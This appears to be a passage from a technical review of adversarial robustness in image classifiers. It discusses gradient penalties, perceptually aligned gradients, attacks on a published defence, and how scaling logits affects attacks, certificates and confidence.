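Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) later tested the gradient penalty on a much larger scale in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, on ImageNet with a penalty on the l1 norm of the loss gradient at unaltered images. Under AutoAttack with an l-infinity budget of 4/255, the model reached 51.58% robust accuracy, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training and 0.00% for standard training. The first-order approximation is therefore good enough to achieve most of the robustness of adversarial training.

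The penalised network's gradients also looked much like those of the adversarially trained one. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this by correlating the size of the gradient at each pixel with the strength of the edges in the photograph. The correlation was about −0.45 for the standard network, whose gradient was larger in flat regions than along edges, and about +0.56 for both robust networks.

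Earlier attempts at gradient penalties on large datasets had done much worse, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced the problem to the activation function, the nonlinear function that a network applies between layers. ReLU, a common choice, sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Training with a gradient penalty requires differentiating the gradient itself, which works badly with such jumps. A ResNet-50 trained with the penalty reached 6.82% robust accuracy with ReLU and 30.00% with GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU. With adversarial training, the same switch changed robust accuracy by only about one point. ResNet-18 also normally uses ReLU, which may be one reason why Helland and VanHoudnos got only parts of objects with the gradient penalty.

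### Gradients that stay near natural images

To make the changes recognisable, the gradient penalty in robust training must shrink some directions more than others. If it shrank a noisy gradient equally in every direction, the gradient would still look like noise after rescaling, and PGD would still follow it because its steps have a fixed size. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proposed that the penalty mainly removes directions that lead away from the data manifold, the small part of pixel space near which natural images lie.

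Around any point x on a smooth manifold, there is a flat tangent space that contains the directions leading to nearby natural images, such as a slightly turned head. Every other direction has a part that leads off the manifold. Let u be a small random perturbation and u_off the part of it perpendicular to the tangent space. Srinivas and colleagues define relative off-manifold robustness for a single class score f as

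ρ = average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))²

A low ρ means that the score reacts much less to changes that take the image off the manifold than to changes in general.

For very small perturbations, ρ is also the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold, so off-manifold robustness is the same property as having a gradient that stays on the manifold. A perturbation u changes the score by about ∇f·u, and the average square of this change over random directions is the squared length of ∇f times the noise variance. For u_off, the average is the squared length of only the off-manifold part times the same variance, so the variance cancels in the ratio ρ. If the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and 4 perpendicular to it, ρ is 16/25 = 0.64. Reducing the perpendicular part to 1 lowers ρ to 0.1, and the gradient then points mostly along the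 manifold.

Pixel space has many more dimensions than the image manifold, so a gradient can lie mostly off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues estimated the manifold of CIFAR-10 with an autoencoder, a network that compressed each image to 128 numbers and then reconstructed it. Each image has 3,072 values, so a gradient in a random direction would have only about 4% of its squared length along the manifold.

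Why would robust training reduce the off-manifold part in particular, when its penalty treats all directions alike? The squared length of the gradient is the sum of an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part:

‖∇f‖² = ‖∇f_on‖² + ‖∇f_off‖²

The classifier needs some of the on-manifold part to give different answers to natural images of different classes, but training can reduce the off-manifold part without lowering accuracy on those images. This argument is exact for a linear classifier with a penalty on the size of its weights, because any weight component perpendicular to all the training data increases the penalty without changing the predictions on that data. The best solution therefore has no such component. Srinivas and colleagues consider the argument plausible for deep networks but acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof.

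They add a distinction between signal and distractor. The signal is the part of an image that carries information about the label, and the distractor is the rest, such as a background equally common in photographs of cats and dogs. An ideal classifier that knew the true distribution of each class would have the gradient

∇ₓ log p(y | x) = ∇ₓ log p(x | y) − Σ_j p(j | x) ∇ₓ log p(x | j)

The distractor contributes the same amount to the gradient for every class, and the probabilities p(j | x) add up to one, so its contribution cancels and only the signal remains. But by this definition, water counts as signal if most of the ships in the training set are on water.

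Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, randomised smoothing and l2 adversarial training, at many strengths and with ten random seeds. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise of the same size. As the strength increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily, while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. Past a certain strength, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

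Srinivas and colleagues also measured how readable the gradients were. They used LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity, to compare each classifier's gradient with the score from a diffusion model, which is the direction in which an image becomes more probable under that model. Similarity rose with the strength of robust training, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They call the three regimes weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness. The network that labels every image "ship" has a constant output and zero gradient, so it is an extreme case of excessive robustness.

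A separate test used MNIST digits with the letter "A" placed above or below each one as a known distractor. The standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger for the adversarially trained network.

This is better evidence than inspection by eye, and it explains how a penalty on all directions can produce a selective result. It is less directly relevant to targeted optimisation. The main comparison used the sum of the gradients for all ten classes on CIFAR-10, and the gradient for the network's predicted class on ImageNet. Neither shows whether the gradient for "ship" at a photograph of a bird contains anything like a ship. The comparison also measured how readable gradient maps were only at natural images, so it does not show what hundreds of steps towards another class would produce.

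Srinivas and colleagues' account is also in some tension with the results of Ilyas and colleagues, whose network learned to classify natural images after training on nothing but adversarial perturbations. It should not have been able to if the noisy part of a standard gradient were useless for natural images. The two accounts may still be compatible. In the two-pixel example, the faint second value belongs to the data as much as the first does, but an autoencoder limited to 128 numbers would probably discard such a small variation. A faint but genuine pattern could then end up in the part of pixel space that Srinivas and colleagues count as off-manifold. This would also fit the loss of accuracy that usually comes with robust training, which is hard to explain if the training removes only useless sensitivity.

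### Interference between features

Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a newer explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. A layer with 20 units can represent more than 20 features by giving them overlapping directions, provided that only a few features are active at a time. This is called superposition. It causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates all those that overlap with it. On ordinary images the interference is small, and the network can suppress it with a threshold. But an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features so that their interference adds up to a large false signal for the target class. The resulting perturbation would look like noise because it is a mixture of many features that have nothing to do with that class.

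Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In the networks they compared closely, adversarial training roughly halved the average interference between features.

Nobody can directly count the features in a real network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of active features. On ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with l2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, reconstruction was better for more robust networks. That fits their hypothesis, but reconstruction error is an indirect measure, and they had no way to change superposition in a real network to test whether its robustness would change too. They also did not study optimised images. If they are right,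 raising a robust network's "deer" score produces antlers because there are fewer ways to raise it through unrelated features.

### Training for readable gradients

If recognisable changes come from the same property that makes a classifier robust, then training for readable gradients might produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tried this without showing the network any perturbed images. Their loss adds a term for each class t to the usual cross-entropy:

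L(x, y) + λ Σ_t [ 1 − cos(∇ₓf_t(x), g(x, t)) ]

Here f_t is the network's output for class t, g(x, t) is the direction the image should change in to become more like class t, and cos is the cosine of the angle between its two arguments. The term depends on the gradient's direction but not its length.

No dataset comes with correct values of g, so the experiments used several substitutes. The simple ones point from the image towards an arbitrary training image of class t, the nearest training image of that class, or the class average. Using the average resembles the two-Gaussian model, where robust weights point along the difference between class means. A more principled substitute is a diffusion model's class-conditional score minus its unconditional score.

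For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Ganz and colleagues report these accuracies, with AutoAttack as the attack:

| Training | Unaltered images | l2, ε = 0.5 | l-infinity, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aligned to one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Aligned to class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned to nearest image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
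| Aligned to diffusion scores | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, l2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, l-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Even training every gradient to point toward a single arbitrary photograph per class gave substantial l2 robustness. Raising λ made the changes more recognisable and the classifier more robust. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, aligning gradients to diffusion scores gave 65.96% accuracy under l2 attack, compared with 46.04% for adversarial training. Adding the alignment term to TRADES raised its l-infinity robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.54% to 45.78%.

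These results suggest that readable gradients are more than a by-product of robustness. But training a network's gradient to point in a specified direction at every training image may also make the network smoother, and the experiment does not separate the effect of gradient direction from that of smoothness. The diffusion scores also add information from a second model that has learned the distribution of the images.

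Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got a related result with a much cruder target. They trained a Swin Transformer on ImageNet to align its class gradients with an edge map of each photograph, again by direction only. Robust accuracy rose from 0.00% to 35.02%, about three fifths of what adversarial training achieved. The edge map is the same for every class's gradient, so it contains no information about what a ship or a deer looks like. Readable gradient maps can therefore come with considerable robustness even when the training target has nothing to do with recognisable changes towards a class. This may be because aligning every class's gradient with the same map leaves fewer directions in which the logits can move apart, though the researchers did not test this.

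The case against the converse, that recognisable changes imply robustness, comes from "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024. It turns each image into a stack of noisy copies at several resolutions, makes a separate prediction from each of several layers of the network, and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax subtracts the largest score in each layer from that layer's scores, then subtracts the largest remaining score for each class from that class's scores, and takes the third-highest result for each class across the layers. The defence needs no adversarial training. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan optimised a blank image for a class such as "cat", cat-like features appeared, which seemed to support their claim of high robustness.

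In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its developers' code and attacked it again, at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, in line with the figures the developers had published with their code. But sharp spikes in the loss, caused mainly by the defence's random noise, kept gradient-based attacks from making progress, and CrossMax obscured the useful gradients further.

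The remedy was to attack a version of the defence that took a plain average instead of using CrossMax, then apply the resulting perturbations to the real defence. On CIFAR-10, this cut robust accuracy to 32.6%, and averaging each gradient over many random draws of the noise lowered it to 27.5%. With more steps, a different loss and a second attack, the final figures were 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100, so most of the claimed robustness was only apparent. These numbers come from 100 test images and have a margin of error of a few percentage points. They replace the results in an earlier version of the evaluation, in which a bug allowed perturbations ten times too large.

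Zhang and colleagues accept that the defence's gradients are highly aligned with human perception but conclude that this does not establish robustness. They mention that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also had interpretable gradients and modest robustness. The AutoAttack figures from Ganz and colleagues also call for some caution, because AutoAttack overestimated the ensemble's robustness. But the networks Ganz and colleagues tested have no random noise or CrossMax to obstruct an attack, so an equally large drop in measured robustness seems unlikely.

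A classifier can produce recognisable changes without being robust because the two properties concern different distances. A long optimisation can produce a cat if the gradient points roughly the right way on average over many steps, and averaging over noise and resolutions may well favour large shapes over fine texture. Robustness requires that no change within a tiny budget alters the classifier's answer, even if the change looks nothing like a cat. The ensemble also adds to the doubt about how much of the coherence in Kaur and colleagues' pictures came from averaging over noise.

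## What multiplying the logits changes, and what it does not

A gradient penalty limits the size of a network's gradients and also changes their direction. Multiplying the logits changes the size of the gradients too, without changing the classifier's predicted classes. So part of the difference between robust and standard classifiers might come from scale alone. Checking this requires first distinguishing four things that are all called logit scaling.

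### Scale before, during and after training

Post-hoc scaling multiplies a trained model's logits by α and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by α has the same effect. Temperature scaling, which is used to correct overconfident networks, works this way.

A training temperature divides the logits inside the loss while the network is still learning, so the network can end up with different weights. The distilled network in Helland and VanHoudnos's comparison was trained at a temperature of 100. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, report that this temperature affects both the direction and the size of the weight updates.

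Multiplying the logits after training can't replace setting the temperature during training, as Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) show in *LiST*. They built networks with a chosen upper limit K on how fast the logits can change as the image changes. Doubling K allows logits twice as large, as does halving the temperature. For a finished network with K = 1, confidence best matched accuracy when the logits were multiplied by about 1.85. When they trained a new network for each value of K, the match was best at a K of about 32. The K = 32 network was also much more accurate, so it had learned something that no multiplier could have added to the K = 1 network.

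The learned scale is the typical size of the logits that a training method produces, and nobody sets it directly. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) plotted the logit gaps of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after several kinds of training, and the histograms had quite different shapes. Two networks with different learned scales also differ in everything else their training changed, so comparing their images does not isolate the effect of scale.

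Finally, the logit that an optimisation reaches is specific to one image and one run. The target logit may be 5 after ten steps and 50 after a thousand, even though the weights and α stay the same. A claim that images with higher logits look more like the class is about this value.

Post-hoc scaling is the simplest of the four to analyse because it changes a single number in a fixed function. Most of its effects follow from algebra.

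### Labels, boundaries and distances

Multiplying the logits by a positive constant α does not change the predicted label, so the decision boundary between two classes, where their logits are equal, stays in place. The gradient of the scaled logit αz_k is α∇z_k, which points in the same direction as ∇z_k but has a different length. A saliency map of a single logit therefore changes only in brightness.

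The distance from an image to the boundary does not change either. Let g = z_y − z_k be the difference between the logits of the current class y and some other class k. If g kept falling at its present rate along the steepest direction, it would reach zero at a distance of

g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖_q

where q is 2 for l2 distance and 1 for l-infinity distance. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, use this estimate to find the nearest boundary in FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Suppose the difference is 2 and its gradient has length 4, so that the boundary is about 0.5 away. With α = 10, the difference is 20, the gradient has length 40 and the estimate is still 0.5. Croce and Hein prove that FAB returns the same altered image for every positive α.

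The estimate assumes a constant slope, which is rarely realistic over a long distance. A Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee instead. It is a number K such that the logits never change by more than K times the distance the image moves:

‖z(x) − z(x′)‖₂ ≤ K‖x − x′‖₂

To get the difference between two logits, one takes the dot product of z with a vector that has 1 in one place, −1 in another and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so a perturbation δ can change the difference by at most √2 · K · ‖δ‖₂. A perturbation that changes the label has to bring the logit gap down to zero, which requires

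‖δ‖₂ ≥ (logit gap) / (√2 · K)

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls the right-hand side a certificate because no shorter perturbation can change the label. With a gap of 2 and K = 1, the certificate is 1.41. Multiplying the logits by α multiplies both the gap and K by α, so the certificate stays the same. Chiron and colleagues write out this cancellation and conclude that a post-hoc temperature can correct a model's confidence but cannot make the model more robust.

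The same bound applies to targeted optimisation. If the target's logit is 2 below the largest, the image has to move at least 2/(√2 · K) before the target becomes the top class, and at least 5/(√2 · K) before the target leads by 3. The minimum distance therefore depends on the size of the gap relative to how fast the gap can change. By the linear estimate, a classifier with a gap of 0.5 and a slope of 0.25 is 2 units from its boundary, four times as far as one with a gap of 2 and a slope of 4, even though its gap is smaller. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) likewise notes that maximising the logit gap during training does not necessarily move the boundary further from the image.

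Brau and colleagues explain that, for two classes, if the difference between the logits has a gradient of length exactly 1 around the decision boundary, then near the boundary that difference equals the distance to it. Multiplying the logits by 3 makes the difference three times the distance. Without knowing the gradient's length, one can't infer anything about distance from the raw logits.

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that nobody can improve the certificate knowing only the gap and K. But for ordinary networks K is unknown, and the quick way to bound it, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, gives a number far too large and so a certificate far too small. The certificate also concerns only the length of a perturbation, not its content, so a perturbation of length 1.41 could be a set of antlers or pure noise.

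### How α mixes the classes

Targeted PGD usually minimises cross-entropy, and α can affect the direction of its steps. For target t and scaled logits, the loss is

L = −αz_t + log Σ_j exp(αz_j)

The gradient of the first term is −α∇z_t. The gradient of the second is Σ_k α exp(αz_k)∇z_k divided by Σ_j exp(αz_j), and these ratios of exponentials are the softmax probabilities p_k(α) of the scaled model. Together they give

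∇ₓL = α Σ_k ( p_k(α) − 1[k = t] ) ∇z_k

where 1[k = t] is 1 for the target and 0 for every other class. Because the optimisation moves against this gradient, it raises the target's logit, whose weight is negative, and lowers the others. The weights always add up to zero, so adding the same function of the image to every logit would not change the direction.

Suppose the logits are (3, 1, 0) and class 2 is the target. Before the factor α in front of the sum, the weights on the three logit gradients are:

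| α | Class 1 | Class 2 (target) | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.39 | −0.68 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.84 | −0.89 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

At α = 10, the step raises the target's logit and lowers that of class 1, which is currently the highest, while class 3 has almost no influence. At α = 0.1, class 3 has almost as much influence as class 1, even though its logit is 3 lower.

As α approaches zero, the probabilities become equal and the weights approach (1/3, −2/3, 1/3). The step then raises the target's logit relative to the average of all the logits. With 1,000 classes, each of the other classes would have a weight of only 0.001, so if their gradients mostly cancelled, the step would point in nearly the same direction as the target's logit gradient. As α grows, the direction approaches the gradient of the gap between the target's logit and that of the class with the highest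 logit. Changing α therefore moves cross-entropy between two other objectives that people use.

How much this changes the picture depends on the network. If the three logit gradients were equally long and at right angles, the directions at α = 0.1 and α = 10 would be 25° apart, but those at α = 1 and α = 10 would differ by about 2°. In a real network, the angles and lengths vary from image to image, and small differences in direction can add up over hundreds of steps.

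With only two classes there is no mixing. Writing o for the other class, the formula reduces to

∇ₓL = −α (1 − p_t) ∇(z_t − z_o)

Here α appears only in the length of the gradient.

### When the gradient fades

The length matters most once the target class has the largest logit. Suppose the optimisation has changed the logits to (1, 3, 0), so the target, class 2, leads by 2. At α = 1 the weights are (0.11, −0.16, 0.04), which still leaves a useful gradient. At α = 10 the classifier gives class 2 a probability of about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the weights on classes 1 and 2 are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and −2 × 10⁻⁹. Gradient saturation has made them roughly 500 million times smaller than they were at the start, when the logits were (3, 1, 0).

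If the steps are proportional to the gradient, the image stops changing. If each step has a fixed length, the optimisation should continue, at least in exact arithmetic. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ to exactly 1, so the target's weight becomes zero while the weight of class 1 does not. The steps then lower the logit of class 1 without directly raising that of class 2. Once the scaled gap passes about 100, the remaining weights also round to zero, and the gradient no longer gives any step rule a direction. Rescaling the logits can therefore weaken or strengthen a cross-entropy attack, as *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) and *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) both report.

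In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues followed this process on an ordinary ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and divided each attack into three stages. In the first, the classifier is at least 90% confident in some other class, and the cross-entropy gradient is close to the difference between that class's logit gradient and the target's. The gradient weakens in the second stage, when no class has 90%, and approaches zero in the third, once the target does, although the target's weight is still −0.1 at exactly 90%. In their experiments, the target logit levelled off under cross-entropy attacks but kept rising under attacks that maximised it directly.

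The logit objective has no such limit, because its derivative with respect to the target logit is always −1, as *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) points out. The gradient with respect to the pixels can still shrink, but only if the network responds less to them.

A small α postpones saturation. In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) reason that if cross-entropy stalls when the gap reaches v, dividing the logits by T should let the original gap grow to v × T before it stalls. They attacked a ResNet-50 and averaged the logits over 50 images. With plain cross-entropy, the gap rose quickly and then stopped growing, after which the target's logit and its rivals' fell together. With T = 5 or T = 20 (α = 0.2 or 0.05), the target logit and the gap kept rising, and the curves for T = 20 looked much like those for the logit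 objective.

Weng and colleagues attribute the plateau to the vanishing gradient, but that is probably only part of the reason. The attacks they build on use only the sign of each derivative, so a small gradient should not slow them down until rounding sets in. At a gap of 10, their example of saturation, a rival's weight is still about 0.00005, far too large to disappear in rounding. The mixing of classes may explain more. Plain cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, and by this stage it mostly compares the target with its nearest rivals, so the target's logit can fall as long as theirs fall too. At T = 20 it compares the target with something closer to the average of all 1,000 classes, so lowering the loss is nearly the same as raising the target's logit alone.

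The experiment was designed to make adversarial images that also fool other networks, and it did not test whether people could recognise the target in them. It shows that scaling the logits after training can change the path of a long optimisation, even when each step uses only the sign of the gradient, but it does not show that the resulting images look any better.

### Where the optimisation stops

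Another way for α to affect the picture is through the rule for stopping. Take two classes and a linear classifier, and suppose the target starts 1 logit behind and gains 0.5 for every unit of distance that the image moves. After a distance d, the gap is

g = −1 + 0.5d

and it reaches zero at d = 2 for every α. The confidence in the target is 1/(1 + exp(−αg)), which reaches 90% when αg = ln 9 ≈ 2.197. That happens at a distance of

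d = 2 + 4.394/α

The table adds the length of a raw gradient step, with a step size of 1, at two points along the way:

| α | Distance to boundary | Distance to 90% confidence | First raw step | Raw step at d = 6.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 19.6 | 0.07 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.4 | 0.37 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.1 | 1.96 | 0.0003 |

If the optimisation stops at 90% confidence, the image moves more than six times as far with α = 0.25 as with α = 4. But in this example all three runs follow the same line, and the run with α = 4 would reach the same image at 19.6 if it continued with steps of fixed length. The difference in distance therefore doesn't show that small logits produce stronger features.

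Stopping after a fixed distance gives the opposite impression. At d = 10 the gap is 4, and the classifier's confidence in the image is 73% with α = 0.25, 98.2% with α = 1 and over 99.9999% with α = 4, although the image resembles the target equally in all three cases. Confidence is therefore a poor basis for comparing pictures from classifiers of different scale. They are better compared at the same distance from the starting image, or after each has been optimised until it stops improving within the same budget.

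A threshold on the logit gap has the same problem if one measures the gap after scaling. Ozbulak and colleagues used a gap of 20 as the target for one of their attacks. With α = 4, a scaled gap of 20 corresponds to an original gap of 5. A rule that stops as soon as the label changes does not depend on α, although a long step may carry the image some way past the boundary.

### Steps and objectives

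Raw steps are proportional to the gradient, so for the logit objective, multiplying the logits by α is the same as multiplying the step size by α. This can make the optimisation progress slowly or overshoot. For cross-entropy, the effect changes during the run. In the linear example, α = 4 gave the longest step at the start and by far the shortest at d = 6.4.

PGD takes fixed-size steps along either the sign of the gradient or the gradient divided by its length, which removes this dependence on the gradient's size. Santurkar and colleagues used fixed-size l2 steps to make their images. For a given number of steps, multiplying the logits by α after training could therefore have affected the images only by changing each class's weight in the gradient or by causing rounding errors.

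Ozbulak and colleagues give a good example of how easily a step rule can distort a comparison of objectives. They first multiplied every gradient by the same constant, then repeated the experiment with the total change per step held equal. The table shows the average number of steps before the classifier's label changed to the target:

| What the attack followed | Same multiplier | Same total change per step |
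|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy gradient | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 80 | 116 |
| Target logit | 134 | 80 |
| Target logit against its nearest rival | 126 | 95 |

The sign method went from fastest to slowest, because its earlier speed had come from the larger steps that taking the sign produced. Results varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 28 to 73 steps, but the reversal is clear enough. Cross-entropy crosses the decision boundary quickly because it lowers the current class's logit while raising the target's. The logit objective crosses later but can then go further, which matters more for producing a picture of the target class than for changing the label.

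If the objective includes a penalty on the image, the result depends on α whatever the step rule. With a scaled logit, Simonyan and colleagues' objective becomes αz_c(x) − λ‖x‖₂², which has its maximum at the same image as z_c(x) − (λ/α)‖x‖₂². Multiplying the logits by four therefore has the same effect on the final image as dividing the penalty by four. If the logit were a linear function w·x, the best image would be αw/(2λ), so setting α = 4 would give the same pattern as α = 1 with four times the contrast. Adding random noise at every step also makes the result depend on α, because α changes the size of the gradient relative to the noise.

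AutoAttack's ratio of logit differences, which Croce and Hein call the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), cancels α by design. For an image of class y and a target t, the targeted version is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. The attack maximises this ratio. For logits (3, 1, 0, −1), with class 1 correct and class 2 the target, it is −2/3.5, or −0.57. With α = 10 it is −20/35, which is the same number. The gradient is the same too, so α has no effect even on raw steps.

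Weng and colleagues cancel α differently, by dividing all the logits by the current gap between the top two before computing cross-entropy. The largest logit is then always exactly 1 above the second largest. When the target class has the largest logit, its probability cannot exceed 73%, so the loss never saturates.

Scale invariance does not make DLR a good objective for producing pictures, because the ratio can rise when the target's logit does not. In the example, lowering the correct class's logit from 3 to 1.5 raises the ratio from −0.57 to −0.25, while the target's logit stays at 1. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits to probabilities for much the same reason.

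DLR does have an advantage in fooling robust networks, though. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, compared the two losses in untargeted attacks with automatically adjusted step sizes. On one robust CIFAR-100 network at a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 44.06% under the cross-entropy attack and 39.59% under DLR. Starting with cross-entropy and switching to DLR lowered it to 39.00%, but the reverse order gave 43.01%. On a CIFAR-10 network of the same architecture, with ten classes instead of a hundred, the results for cross-entropy and DLR differed by only about two percentage points. The choice of objective matters even for a genuinely robust classifier, and scaling the logits after training partly changes the cross-entropy objective.

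The effects of α on a finished model are:

| Objective or stopping rule | With raw gradient steps | With sign or length-normalised steps |
|---|---|---|
| Target logit | Multiplies step length by α | None |
| Logit gap | Multiplies step length by α | None |
| Cross-entropy, two classes | Changes step length; large α saturates sooner | None until rounding |
| Cross-entropy, three or more classes | Changes step length and the mix of classes; large α saturates sooner | Changes the mix of classes; rounding at large α |
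| DLR | None | None |
| Target logit with a penalty on the image | Larger α weakens the penalty | Larger α weakens the penalty |
| Stop when the label changes | No effect on the boundary; longer steps may overshoot it | No effect on the boundary |
| Stop at a set confidence or scaled gap | Larger α stops nearer the start | Larger α stops nearer the start |
| Stop after a set number of steps | Distance depends on step length | Step length unaffected |

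## The logits of robust classifiers, and whether their small scale causes the effect

Robust classifiers usually produce smaller logits than standard ones, and this may be why they also produce more recognisable changes. Rescaling a trained network's logits can't move its decision boundaries, so if small logits matter, they probably matter during training, when scale can affect what the network learns.

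### How the logits differ

Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, trained some ResNet-18 models in the standard way and others adversarially, using ten-step PGD with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. They used three random seeds for each training method and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack's cross-entropy and DLR attacks.

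| Dataset | Training | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 74.0% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 76.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 49.1% | 19.3% |

The figures for adversarial training come from epoch 40 of 200.

On CIFAR-10, the standard network's largest logit was high for most images and spread roughly symmetrically around the mean. The robust network's largest logit was low for most images and high for a few, giving a long right tail. Its logit gaps were also much smaller, most often close to zero and rarely larger than 5. On CIFAR-100, both networks' largest logits were higher than on CIFAR-10, and the standard network's gaps were smaller. The robust network still had smaller logits and gaps than the standard network.

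Cross-entropy gives a simple reason to expect this. Suppose a two-class network labels a share q of its attacked training images correctly, and its gap is always g, in favour of the right class for those images and the wrong class for the rest. Its average loss is

q · log(1 + exp(−g)) + (1 − q) · log(1 + exp(g))

which is lowest at g = log(q/(1 − q)). With q = 99% the best gap is 4.6, and with q = 70% it is 0.85. Confident mistakes are expensive, and a network makes many more mistakes when PGD is attacking it. Training would therefore favour small logits even if they did nothing for robustness.

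The change over training fits this explanation. Standard training quickly raised the largest logit for nearly all images, whereas adversarial training raised it for only some until late in the run. After about epoch 100, the robust network's logits on its training images looked much like a standard network's, although the network was still robust. On test images, its logits stayed small and skewed. Adversarial training often overfits at this stage, so the network probably made few mistakes on the training images, and large logits add little to the loss when the predictions are correct.

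The large logits in this late stage were on training images, while the robust accuracy was measured on test images, so this stage is not quite a counterexample to the idea that robustness needs small logits. Scaling the logits after training is a better counterexample, because it can make a robust network's logit gaps far larger than a standard network's without changing any predicted labels.

### Why large gaps still mark the robust images

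Within a single robust network, the images with large gaps resisted attack best. This seems to contradict the comparison between networks, where the network with smaller gaps was more robust. The standard network's robust accuracy was zero regardless of the gap's size.

The contradiction disappears if one looks at distance instead of the gap. By the linear estimate, the distance to the decision boundary is the gap divided by how fast it can change. Take an attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5 and these made-up values:

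| Image | Gap | Slope | Estimated distance | Attack succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a standard network | 10 | 40 | 0.25 | Yes |
| In a robust network | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | No |
| Another in the same robust network | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | Yes |

If slopes are similar within a network, a larger logit gap means a more distant decision boundary. But slopes can differ enormously between networks trained differently, so raw gaps are a poor way to compare distances across them.

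Seguin and colleagues interpret the result differently, describing small gaps between logits as a requirement for robust responses overall. They support this with a simplified mathematical model in which attacks disturb the logits most where the gap is large. Their account reasonably describes the networks they trained, but it overstates what robustness requires, because rescaling the logits can enlarge the gaps.

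The two kinds of network were also confident about different images, so no single α could turn one network's logits into the other's. The robust networks were confident about clear shapes on plain backgrounds, and the standard ones about a more varied set. Seguin and colleagues ranked the test images in each class by confidence. Between a robust and a standard network, 11.8% of images changed position by more than half the length of the ranking, compared with 1.1% between two robust networks.

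### Confidence when right and when wrong

Robust classifiers also tend to be more confident when they are correct. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured the confidence margin, which is the largest softmax probability minus the second largest. Across a varied set of published robust models, the typical margin was larger for correct answers than for wrong ones, on both unaltered and attacked images. Standard classifiers under attack often gave wrong answers with a margin close to 1.

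For this comparison, Bai and colleagues shifted and rescaled each image's logits to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This cancels any positive scaling factor α, so the pattern must come from the relative sizes of an image's logits, not their overall scale.

MixedNUTS uses the pattern to combine a standard classifier with a robust one without further training. With w for the weight on the robust classifier, the combined probabilities are

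p_mixed = (1 − w) · p_standard + w · p_robust

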